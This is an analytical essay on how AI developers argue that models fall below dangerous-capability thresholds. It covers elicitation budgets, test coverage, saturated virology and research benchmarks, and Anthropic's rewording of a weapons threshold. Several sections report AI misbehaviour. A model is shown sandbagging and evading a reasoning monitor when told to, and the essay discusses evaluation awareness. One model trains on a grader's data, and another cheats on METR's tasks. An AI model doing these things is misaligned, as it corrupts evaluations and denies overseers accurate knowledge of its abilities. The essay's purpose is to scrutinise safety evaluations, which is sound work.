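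Small token budgets also hide the abilities that matter most. AISI found that the tokens a model needs rise with the time a skilled person would need for the same task, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed AISI's simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated the longest hacking task, measured in human working time, that a model would have an 80% chance of completing. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

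Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones did. If a company keeps the same budget from one generation to the next, its tests may therefore understate each new model's abilities by more than the last one's. METR (2026) suggests that a raw score is good enough if a larger budget hardly changes it, but that if scores keep rising with the budget, the measure has to take that into account. Readers can't apply this rule to a system card that gives a score without the budget.

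### Where more effort adds little

Better elicitation doesn't always reveal more ability. All six models reached their limit on HealthBench within the usual computing budget, but HealthBench consists of clinical questions, so it's weak evidence about how much a model could help someone make a weapon. AISI thinks extra computing power helps most where a model can check its own work, as in programming, hacking and mathematics. If so, it may help less on some biology tests, where the only real check is an experiment.

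A more elaborate scaffold may not help either. In February 2026, METR compared its standard scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with the standard scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. A company that used a competent standard scaffold on software tasks would probably have reached the same conclusion with one of these products.

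METR had found something similar with much older models. According to PulseAugur's *METR measures post-training enhancements on GPT-4, finding significant capability gains*, OpenAI's own further training added 26 percentage points to the performance of agents built on GPT-4, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's changes to prompts and tools then added a smaller gain that was not statistically significant. This suggests that outsiders may find it hard to make a competently trained model much more dangerous, and that a developer who tests an early checkpoint, before most of this training, could badly underestimate the finished model.

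### Anthropic's disclosure in 2024

Companies sometimes skip even simple elicitation methods. In October 2024, after a year under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic listed the ways it had fallen short of the policy's exact requirements. Some of its evaluations had lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting". (In best-of-N, the model produces several answers and the tester keeps the best one.) Anthropic had recorded these omissions in its internal capability report. It believed the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low, and it began to track such gaps.

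Anthropic may well have been right, since a missing technique matters only if the model is close to the threshold. But it published no estimate of what the missing techniques would have added, so outsiders had to take its judgement on trust. The same list suggests that elicitation may suffer when time is short. Anthropic finished its latest evaluations three days late because its staff were still improving their elicitation. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work.

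### The margin for later improvement

The fourth premise requires a below-threshold finding to hold until the next assessment. In the meantime, users may write better scaffolds, and more of them can afford large token budgets as the price of tokens falls. The Astra system card calls its results a "lower bound", so OpenAI needs reason to think that any improvement likely before the next tests is smaller than the gap between the result and the threshold.

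Anthropic's original policy included a margin of this kind, a "6x scaling buffer". A model that stayed below the warning level in its tests was meant to be far enough from the dangerous ability that it would not reach it with about six times as much scale, measured roughly by training compute. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. It could not predict a buffer with confidence using its existing techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but thought that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

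Weak elicitation alone could use up a sixfold buffer. AISI cites gains equivalent to five to twenty times the training compute, so testers who missed improvements of that size could be wrong about a model before anyone had trained a larger one. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different work, and a company that already elicits well has less left to miss.

Suppose a company decided that a model would be dangerous if it could reliably complete hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours. By AISI's estimates, a test with 2.5 million tokens would put the best models at about two hours, apparently a fourfold margin. With 50 million tokens, the same models would be at about 14 hours, well past the threshold.

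Evaluators can also build in a safety margin by projecting progress some months ahead. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it projected the trend in the length of tasks that models can complete six months ahead, using aggressive assumptions. It concluded that further development would pose low risk for the threats it considered if the trend held, but it could not rule out a sudden jump, for example from a breakthrough in algorithms. The assessment also relied partly on OpenAI's own statements about elicitation and the model's expected abilities. The trend may also depend on the testing budget. In AISI's hacking tests, progress over the past year was about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, so a forecast based on the smaller budget would have started too low and risen too slowly.

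### Models that hold back

These methods all assume that the model is trying to do well, and a sandbagging model is not. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe several ways sandbagging could happen. A model might strategically hide what it can do, or a malicious developer might train it to fool evaluators. A developer could also cause sandbagging by accident, for instance if training meant to stop a model from refusing only replaces its open refusals with poor answers.

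More testing effort may not overcome sandbagging. A model that deliberately fails a hacking exercise can do so with 50 million tokens as easily as with 2 million. Its attempts also aren't independent, because every failure has the same cause, so even 300 failures in a row would be little evidence of what it could do.

OpenAI tested whether Astra could hide sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, if told to. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when it was told to underperform. A second AI model then checked Astra's written reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On a software test, it caught none of Astra's cases. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly,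 the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

These experiments measure an ability and give no evidence that Astra sandbags on its own. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on the weapons test, mentioning the monitor without asking Astra to hide anything made little difference to how many cases the monitor caught. But a company can no longer conclude that a model was trying simply because its reasoning looks honest. Astra can also do more without writing its reasoning down. AISI estimated that it could solve mathematics problems this way that take a person about 31 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautioned that the 31-minute figure might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

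A model has to know when it is being tested to sandbag only on tests. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5, and in 51% at the highest setting. Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were therefore not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. METR had a similar concern about Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

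Apollo and METR were discussing tests of how a model chooses to behave. Evaluation awareness damages those tests most directly, because a model may behave well only while it thinks someone is watching. Awareness undermines a test of ability only if the model also has a reason to do badly. Most models probably have no such reason most of the time, since training rewards them for doing well on tasks. The threshold itself could create one, if a model understood that a high score would lead its developer to restrict or retrain it.

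It would not be reassuring if a model mentioned tests less often. Apollo said of GPT-5.6, in remarks quoted by the news site Forkast, that the model might be less aware of being tested, or its awareness might be less visible to evaluators.

### What training and internal inspection can recover

Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, staged a contest to see whether testers could catch a sandbagging model. A red team prepared five models. Two of them performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives, to cause false alarms. A blue team then had to work out which models were sandbagging.

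In the first round, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, try different prompts and inspect their internal activity, but could not train them. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and flagging all three harmless models as sandbagging. The red team had trained its sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, and their wrong answers looked like real mistakes. In the second round, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It identified the sandbagging model it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly.

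Inspecting the models' internals was more useful than reading their answers. The blue team used probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tests, but the harmless models' odd habits also triggered them, and the blue team struggled to tell when to trust them. Some other internal methods looked promising after the contest, but by then the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging, so this is much weaker evidence that the methods would work in a real evaluation.

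Fine-tuning gave the best result. After training on a single correct answer to a question from the relevant test, both sandbagging models recovered their full performance. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the blue team still struggled to tell the sandbagging models from the harmless ones. This matters little for a below-threshold finding, because the company needs to know what the model can do, and it can use the score after training whether or not the model had been holding back.

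The kind of training mattered a great deal. Training on other tests, where the models weren't sandbagging, didn't restore their performance, and neither did training them not to refuse. A helpful-only model may therefore still sandbag, even though developers rely on such models to show what a model could do if it didn't refuse. The correct answers in the contest also came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. The developer of the world's most capable model has no stronger one to supply correct answers, and for some dangerous tasks no human expert could supply them either.

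Taylor and colleagues add that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that sandbag on their own. They used questions with clear right answers. The contest and an earlier trial included only ten models, too few to estimate how often the method would fail. For now, they recommend that developers train models on examples from the evaluation to remove any sandbagging. According to the Astra system card, OpenAI used prompting and scaffolding in its capability tests. The card lists fine-tuning among the things that might bring out more capability.

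## Coverage: whether the tests match the threshold

Even if a model performs as well as it can on every test, a below-threshold finding can be wrong because the tests measured the wrong thing. Coverage is how fully the tests address the abilities and routes to harm that a threshold describes. Before making a finding, a company has to describe the threat as a threshold, choose proxy tests for it, and decide what score should cause concern, and it can make a mistake at any of these steps.

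In biology, for example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) sets a threshold that a model reaches if it can "significantly help" people with basic training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make known weapons. One of the company's proxy tests is a multiple-choice virology quiz with images, and the company treats any score of at least 22.1%, the average for human experts, as notable. The threshold is wrong if the danger comes mainly from people it leaves out. The quiz is a poor proxy if models mainly help in ways it can't measure, such as working out why an experiment failed. The 22.1% cut-off is too high if a dangerous model could score below it.

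A good test can still produce a misleading score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company gave only to selected partners in April, reports a score of 0.81 on a long virology task with a cut-off of 0.80. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports that Mythos 5 scored only 0.77 on the same task, although it was the most capable model Anthropic had trained. (Fable 5 is the same model with extra safeguards, and is open to the public.) Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave shorter answers and often skipped small steps that earned marks. The company did not believe that the model's ability had declined. If Anthropic had relied on this cut-off alone, it would have cleared Mythos 5 despite flagging the less capable Mythos Preview.

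Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. In a forecasting task, Mythos Preview found the data the grader would use and trained its forecasting program on it. Anthropic caught this with its checks and excluded such attempts, but a company without those checks would have overestimated the model.

### What quizzes, experts and trials can rule out

It also matters how hard a test is compared with the real task. If people with more training than the threshold describes can't do something with a model's help, beginners probably can't either. But if the test gives people less time or fewer tools than real attackers would have, a failure is much weaker evidence.

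Quizzes take the least effort, and a company can repeat them on every version of a model. A low score suggests that the model lacks knowledge needed to guide a beginner, but doesn't rule out other kinds of help. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a beginner would ask the right questions, notice the model's mistakes or manage the laboratory work. Anthropic lists practical laboratory skill and the difficulty of obtaining materials among the factors that are still hard to quantify.

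Expert red-teaming has broader coverage, because specialists can follow up on an answer and explore routes that no quiz includes. More than a dozen experts tested Mythos Preview and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant that it would save an expert meaningful time, a 3 that it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 that it offered rare insights that few experts could provide. The median was 2, only two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. Anthropic had decided that a median of 2 would be a meaningful sign that the model could help people with basic training. For its higher threshold, on new kinds of weapon, the sign would be a 4 from at least a third of the experts. The ratings therefore suggested that the model had crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one.

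These experts were estimating how much the model would help someone else. They might overestimate this because they ask better questions and catch more errors than a beginner would, or underestimate it because they already know things a beginner would need to learn. Several thought the model helped most in areas the user knew least about. One cautioned that this impression might arise partly because people don't recognise errors outside their own field.

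In a controlled uplift trial, some people do a task with the model and others do it with only the internet, so the company can measure the model's help directly. Anthropic had biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons, write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure for 18 errors, any one of which would have made it fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, and Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the six people with only the internet, but none produced a complete procedure.

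The trial was easier than the situation in the threshold because the participants had PhDs and only had to write the procedure, not carry it out. Their failure is therefore some evidence that beginners would fail too. But they had only 16 hours, and a real group could spend months correcting its mistakes. The trial was also small. If 12 people all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 22%, by the same calculation as for repeated attempts. Differences between groups are hard to interpret. People who used the newer Claude Opus 4.6 made more critical errors (6.6) than an earlier group who used Opus 4.5 (5.6), possibly because the earlier group could spread its work over four days instead of three.

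The model's average in this trial supported a finding that it was below the basic-training threshold, but the experts' ratings and the quiz were evidence against that finding. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident either way and applied the safeguards for that threshold.

### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer measure gains in ability. Easy tests are especially likely to saturate, but they are very useful while models still fail them.

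Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have crossed a capability threshold, and 99 of those 100 can pass an easy test. If half of the other 900 also pass, 451 models fail, and only one of them has crossed. Failing therefore lowers the chance that a model has crossed from 10% to about 0.2%, which strongly supports a below-threshold finding. Passing raises it only to 18%. Now suppose that models in general have improved, so that 95% of those below the threshold also pass. The chance that a model has crossed is then 10.4% after a pass, almost the same as before the test, and the company no longer has a failed test as its best evidence against a crossing.

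These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's virology tests show a similar pattern:

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Virology quiz with images | 0.221 | 0.483 | 0.574 | 0.56 |

All three models scored more than twice as high as the human experts on the quiz, so the quiz can no longer support a finding that any of them is below the basic-training threshold. Nor does it show that they have crossed the threshold, for the reasons that apply to any quiz. By April, Anthropic had dropped the biology tests that Opus 4.5 had saturated.

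Anthropic had also used tests of AI research ability to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold when the model failed them, but recent models passed the cut-offs on all but one of these tests. In one test, a model has to make the training of a language model run faster. Anthropic estimated that a fourfold speed-up would take a skilled person four to eight hours, and Mythos Preview's average speed-up was almost 52-fold. The company concluded that the set of tests "no longer provides evidence" that models are short of the threshold. It had to rely more on trends in overall performance, which are noisy, and on reports from employees, which it called "inherently subjective".

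Harder tests can delay the problem. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to develop gene therapies, supplied an unpublished task in which the solver uses measurements of RNA sequences to predict how other sequences will perform and to design better ones. It had already given the task to 57 people at the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic set one cut-off at the 75th percentile of their scores and a second at the best human score. Mythos Preview's average score passed the first cut-off on both parts of the task but did not pass the second on either. In June, one of Mythos 5's eight attempts beat the best human design.

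By then, Anthropic had found that its original measures no longer best distinguished its latest models, so it added new ones without setting cut-offs for them. It describes the task as "necessary but insufficient", so a model's failure would be informative, but success would not show how much the model could help someone make a weapon.

Much of the case about Mythos 5 and new kinds of weapon therefore rested on exercises with people. Anthropic's strongest sign that the model had crossed the threshold came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken an average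 of 72.5 working days without AI.

Anthropic took this as a sign that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but six teams are too few to be sure. If all six had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. The exercise had no comparison group working without the model, so nobody knows how large the specialists' advantage would have been. It was also about protecting plants, which is quite different from the threat that the threshold describes.

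The evidence that Mythos 5 is below the threshold has similar weaknesses. Five teams of three used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and none produced a plan without critical gaps. With so few teams, the true success rate could be as high as 45%. Experts also found that the model rarely produced new ideas, made its designs too complicated and sometimes continued with plans after identifying flaws in them. But the experts judged the designs on paper, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could not test them in a laboratory before release, so it couldn't directly assess whether they would work. It concluded that Mythos 5 was near the threshold but had not crossed it, and called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

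### The 2026 change to the novel-weapons threshold

That judgement also depended on the wording of the threshold, which Anthropic had rewritten two weeks earlier. The table compares the wording in versions 3.1 (April 2026) and 3.4 (July) of the policy.

| | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" threat actors make or obtain a weapon and use it | "Functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons |
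| Who uses it | For example, moderately resourced teams backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programmes |
| How much of the work it covers | Not specified | Everything from design to deployment that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists, such as a few hundred |
| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

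The new threshold is harder to reach in the most important respect. A model that made every stage of a weapons programme faster would "significantly help" but might not replace a leading specialist at any stage. The new threshold is also broader in one way, because it covers weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, while the old one covered only those that were far worse. The new text is more precise too, describing the kind of team Anthropic has in mind and giving a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline.

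Anthropic made the change in version 3.3, on 26 May, and said it was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". It had explained the problem more fully in April, when it acknowledged that under a "very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already provided significant help to the relevant people, simply by making them more productive. Anthropic said it had instead meant to describe the risk of a large change in what attackers could do, like the change that continuous access to a world-leading expert would bring, and that it expected to revise the policy to reflect this. It also argued that the higher threshold would be meaningless if a model reached it merely by having the abilities in the lower one.

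This is a reasonable case for a change, because a threshold that ordinary productivity gains can trigger doesn't identify the models that need special protection. Anthropic had also been applying the stricter meaning before it changed the text, since its April tests compared Mythos Preview with top research teams. But this means the April finding relied on a reading that was not in the policy's words. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of changes to companies' terms, reports that Anthropic called the revision a clarification, though for anyone who had read the old text literally, it changed which models cross the threshold.

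In June, Anthropic wrote that it thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is very close to the old wording, although Anthropic did not say whether the uplift extended to weapons far worse than COVID-19. In its Risk Report of 14 August, Anthropic took the same position on its models generally. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic found that the models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold.

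Critics worry that a company can keep a below-threshold finding by changing the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) thought it reasonable to treat the replacement of scarce experts as the main danger, but worried about considering only that route. A model might instead speed up many ordinary researchers, or help a team that already has its experts. Mowshowitz expects companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed it even if it hasn't. On this view, the company's judgement replaces the commitment it made in advance. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes loosen a rule, but wants a much stronger justification when a decision is pending, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to loosen the rule.

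This worry is hard to dismiss because Anthropic changed the threshold seven weeks after acknowledging that models already met its literal wording. It could have kept the old threshold as a lower one with lighter requirements and added the new one above it. Google DeepMind's "tracked" levels do something similar, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy suggests that earlier thresholds may be sensible for automated research.

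Between April and July, Anthropic also made the automated-research threshold harder to reach. In April, the test for dramatic acceleration was whether AI progress was twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. By July, progress also had to be twice the fastest rate Anthropic had observed over at least three generations of models without such help. Mowshowitz found this wording harder to follow but did not object to it.

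The finding about Mythos 5 had less effect on Anthropic's safeguards against misuse than one might expect. For a model past the novel-weapons threshold, the company plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, and it did much of this anyway. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The company planned to give only vetted users access to Mythos 5's biological abilities. The larger gap was in security, where Anthropic would have fallen short of its own non-binding recommendation if Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold. It recommends that any developer with a model past this threshold be able to show that even well-resourced attackers could not cause catastrophic harm by stealing it. In June, however, it said that a determined and highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting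 the unprotected model, for example by stealing the weights.

### The version tested and the version used

Training continues during testing, so the results may describe a different version of the model from the one people use. This is most likely with the slowest tests. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots of Mythos Preview and reported the highest score. Red-teaming and uplift trials took longer, so it ran them on a single earlier snapshot. It compared the snapshots' scores on automated tests and was confident that the earlier one had comparable abilities. But Mythos Preview scored above the cut-off on most of the automated virology tests, and saturated tests may not show a difference that matters.

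For Mythos 5, Anthropic again used an earlier version for red-teaming, uplift trials and the automated tests linked to the basic-training threshold. This time it did not directly compare that version with the final model, though it expected the relevant abilities to be "broadly similar". Further training can make a large difference, as METR found with GPT-4, though Anthropic's expectation may well be right, especially if little training remained. Anthropic also considered Mythos 5 the model closest to the novel-weapons threshold, and much of the evidence of its limitations came from the earlier version. The final model was tested in the crop-disease exercise and the two automated tests related to new kinds of weapon, and it did well in all of them.

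Employees may start using a model before most of these tests are complete. In February 2026, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before making an early version of Mythos Preview widely available to its staff. This was the first time it had held such a review, and it did so because it was worried about the model's likely abilities. The review was meant to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems, and it did not settle whether the model had crossed a capability threshold. Staff had been using the model for six weeks by the time Anthropic published its findings.

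These early reviews have since become more formal, but they are still short. According to Mowshowitz, the August Risk Report describes them as mostly discussions among the main people involved, with evidence largely or entirely from older checkpoints. The report also covers "Model 2", an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic first used it only in places with better controls, and The Next Web reports that it has not been through the full set of pre-release tests. Anthropic has no plans to release it, but two of the company's thresholds, on sabotage and automated research, mainly concern what models do inside AI companies. Mowshowitz suggested that the main review should perhaps come before wide internal use, but acknowledged that this would be expensive.

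Early use can matter for biology too, because some of the people with access are not employees. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models. Staff who later reviewed the suspicious conversations found no clearly concerning misuse. In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get unauthorised access to several models. They had access to one of these, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks, with no filter to block dangerous biology.

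## How company reports record the finding

Outsiders can judge a below-threshold finding only by what the company publishes about it. A useful document quotes the threshold, gives the tests and their cut-offs, describes how the testers elicited the model's capabilities, and states how sure the company is. It also lets readers work out which results would have changed the conclusion, because the tests support the conclusion only if some result could have changed it.

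Automated AI research is a good area to look for these things in. OpenAI and Anthropic both published findings on it in the second half of 2026, when their models were capable enough that it was no longer obvious whether they were below the threshold.

### OpenAI: Astra above High, Sol below it

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is High for AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every researcher at the company a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research, as shown by either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Both thresholds describe what happens to a research organisation, so any test of the model alone measures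 them only indirectly.

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold and GPT-6.2 Sol did not. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quoted the decision and praised the company for admitting that Astra had crossed the threshold. The quoted passage doesn't explain why the ratings differ. The system card covers the tests in a separate section, "Evaluations used to assess High AI Self-Improvement capabilities". The simplest explanation for the difference is that Sol is weaker, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's frontier model for the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient model for everyday work.

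A weaker model can still matter, because a model's effect on a whole company's research depends on its price and speed as well as its best performance. Researchers might run many copies of Sol for the cost of one attempt by Astra. To distinguish the two models convincingly, OpenAI would need to compare them at equal cost as well as on the same tasks.

OpenAI's summaries also make negative findings sound more certain than positive ones. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI said it was "treating" its three new models as High in biology and cybersecurity, which leaves room for doubt about whether they were. For self-improvement, it wrote that none of them "reach our High threshold". A summary can't include every caveat, but anyone who read only this one would think the negative finding was firmer, although negative findings are usually harder to establish.

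OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released externally that meets the High threshold for self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra, whose system card came out on 3 September, was therefore below the threshold, and the company's flagship line crossed it within about eleven weeks. The word "externally" leaves open whether an unreleased model met the threshold earlier, which would matter because a model that speeds up OpenAI's research does so mainly inside the company.

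OpenAI was least explicit about the finding with the largest consequences, that Astra is below Critical for self-improvement. The passage with the ratings mentions Critical only for cybersecurity. The card's table of contents lists tests for Critical biological and cybersecurity capabilities, but for self-improvement it lists only tests for High and some "additional informational assessments". So much depends on the self-improvement finding that it deserves its own section, though OpenAI may have thought it obvious that Astra cannot fully automate AI research, and few people would disagree.

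METR (2026), an outside evaluator, tested an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and concluded in June that it did not meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR had tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. But Sol cheated in some attempts, and discarding these left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR's best estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 hours (less than two working days) to 11,400 hours (more than five working years).

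METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. This is a sensible inference, but the measurement designed for the purpose contributed almost nothing to it. The trend works like the prior in the Bayesian calculation, and a finding based on the prior would miss a sudden jump in capabilities. METR's account is still a good example for company reports in one respect, because METR states which evidence failed and what it used instead.

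### Findings by comparison

Much of the biology evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra compares it with earlier models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found "mixed changes relative to earlier models", with no distinct step change in biological capabilities. SecureBio tested several configurations, including one without the model's own biological safeguards or the filters around it, so refusals are unlikely to explain the result. The result supports leaving Astra below Critical in biology if OpenAI was right to put the earlier models there.

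Mowshowitz noted that GPT-6.2 Astra's scores had fallen slightly on the tests for High and risen slightly on those for Critical. Mowshowitz doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating in biology but was "not so confident" that it didn't, partly because of possible sandbagging. OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. A small fall in scores is therefore harder to interpret than it would have been for an older model.

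Anthropic has also used comparison. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, Anthropic concluded overall that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. A reader therefore has to turn to another document to judge whether the finding about the stronger model is convincing.

### Anthropic's August finding on automated research

Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August 2026 is 186 pages long and covers events up to 15 July. Its chapter on misalignment lists numbered claims that a critic can challenge one at a time, while the chapter on automated research is less formal. Anthropic concluded that none of its models, including the unreleased Model 2, had reached the automated-research threshold. To support this, it had to argue both that its models could not replace its research staff and that they had not doubled the pace of AI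 progress.

Anthropic had a new test, CoBench, for whether a model could replace its research staff. According to Mowshowitz, it consists of internal problems that Anthropic has since solved, and the model has to diagnose the root cause of each. Anthropic removed the problems that Claude Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. It thinks a model that scored 85% could fully substitute for those staff.

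| Model | CoBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Level that would represent full substitution | 85% |

This comes closer than most company evidence to specifying what would change the conclusion. Model 2 is 22 points short, nearly three times its lead over Mythos Preview. If the test had only 100 problems, chance could easily move a score by five points but would be very unlikely to move it by 22. Diagnosing problems is also clearly part of a researcher's job, so a model that fails at it this often cannot replace the whole staff.

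But Mythos Preview outscored Mythos 5, which is odd because Mythos 5 is supposed to be the more capable model and the company had removed the problems that Mythos Preview found easiest. Chance could explain this if the test is small. Mythos 5 might also be no better at diagnosis, or the test might have failed to bring out its ability, as one of the virology tests did.

The filtering also means that the 62.8% is not the share of Anthropic's research problems that Model 2 can diagnose. As a hypothetical example, if the filtering removed a third of the original problems and Model 2 could solve all of those, the model would be able to diagnose about 75% of the original set. The 85% is meaningful only for the problems that remain, and Anthropic would have to choose a new figure if it filtered the test again.

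Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 also depends on the measure. Model 2 scored 12.5 points higher on CoBench but only 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's general capabilities index, a lead Mowshowitz equated with about a month of progress. He suspected that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic had not trained the model in a broad range of skills. If so, a general index could miss a model that is especially good at AI research, the ability the threshold concerns.

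### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

CoBench provides little evidence about how much a model would accelerate research. A model that can diagnose 63% of difficult problems might double the pace of research without being able to replace the researchers.

Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the pace had doubled. According to an article on the brokerage site Webull, the company also reported that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases. Both statements can be true because writing code is only part of the work. If coding used to take 40% of the time on a project and AI reduced that to nothing, the project would take 60% as long, or go about 1.7 times as fast. The pace would have doubled if coding had taken 50% of the time. To check Anthropic's judgement, an outsider would need to know how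 much work AI has removed and how much still has to wait for experiments, computing power or human decisions.

Anthropic also tracks the pace of progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. When it corrected the Mythos Preview system card in April, Anthropic renamed its version so that readers would not confuse it with the public index. In the August report, the Opus models were on the line projected from earlier progress, and the Mythos models were several months ahead of it. Anthropic believed that AI had not caused the jump to Mythos.

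The explanation matters because the threshold counts only acceleration caused by automation. If the index rose twice as fast, Anthropic could still find that no model had crossed the threshold, by attributing the rise to a breakthrough by its human researchers. That might be true, but outsiders can't easily check it, and even staff find it harder to judge as people and models share more of the work. Mowshowitz found it hard to reconcile the index with AI having had so little effect, and suggested that progress might be getting harder while AI was speeding it up. In that case the index could stay on trend while researchers came to depend heavily on AI.

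The worst outcome Anthropic describes is progress that feeds on itself until one year brings the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in scale. The company treats a doubling, a much smaller change, as a possible early warning of this, so a false negative would mainly leave it less time to prepare.

Preparation was incomplete. Anthropic plans to have four measures in place by the time a model reaches the threshold:

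- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
- full logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems would check for problems;
- systematic assessments of its models' alignment;
- internal testers who are better at getting around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes together.

Mowshowitz judged that the company was not close to having all of these, and that they would not be enough anyway. A company in this position has a reason to prefer finding that no model has crossed the threshold, even if nobody consciously acts on that reason.

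### How the stated confidence changed

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quoted Anthropic's statement that "we are less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports". Anthropic was less confident because its most concrete tests had saturated. It also saw signs that its models were speeding up research.

In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research as very low. *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, records that Anthropic made the April finding with less confidence than for any earlier model. The company still judged that the model could not replace its researchers, especially the senior ones. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, released after August, Anthropic again rated the risk as low.

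| Document | Anthropic's judgement on automated research | Stated confidence or support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk Report, February 2026 | Risk very low | A case that METR reviewed |
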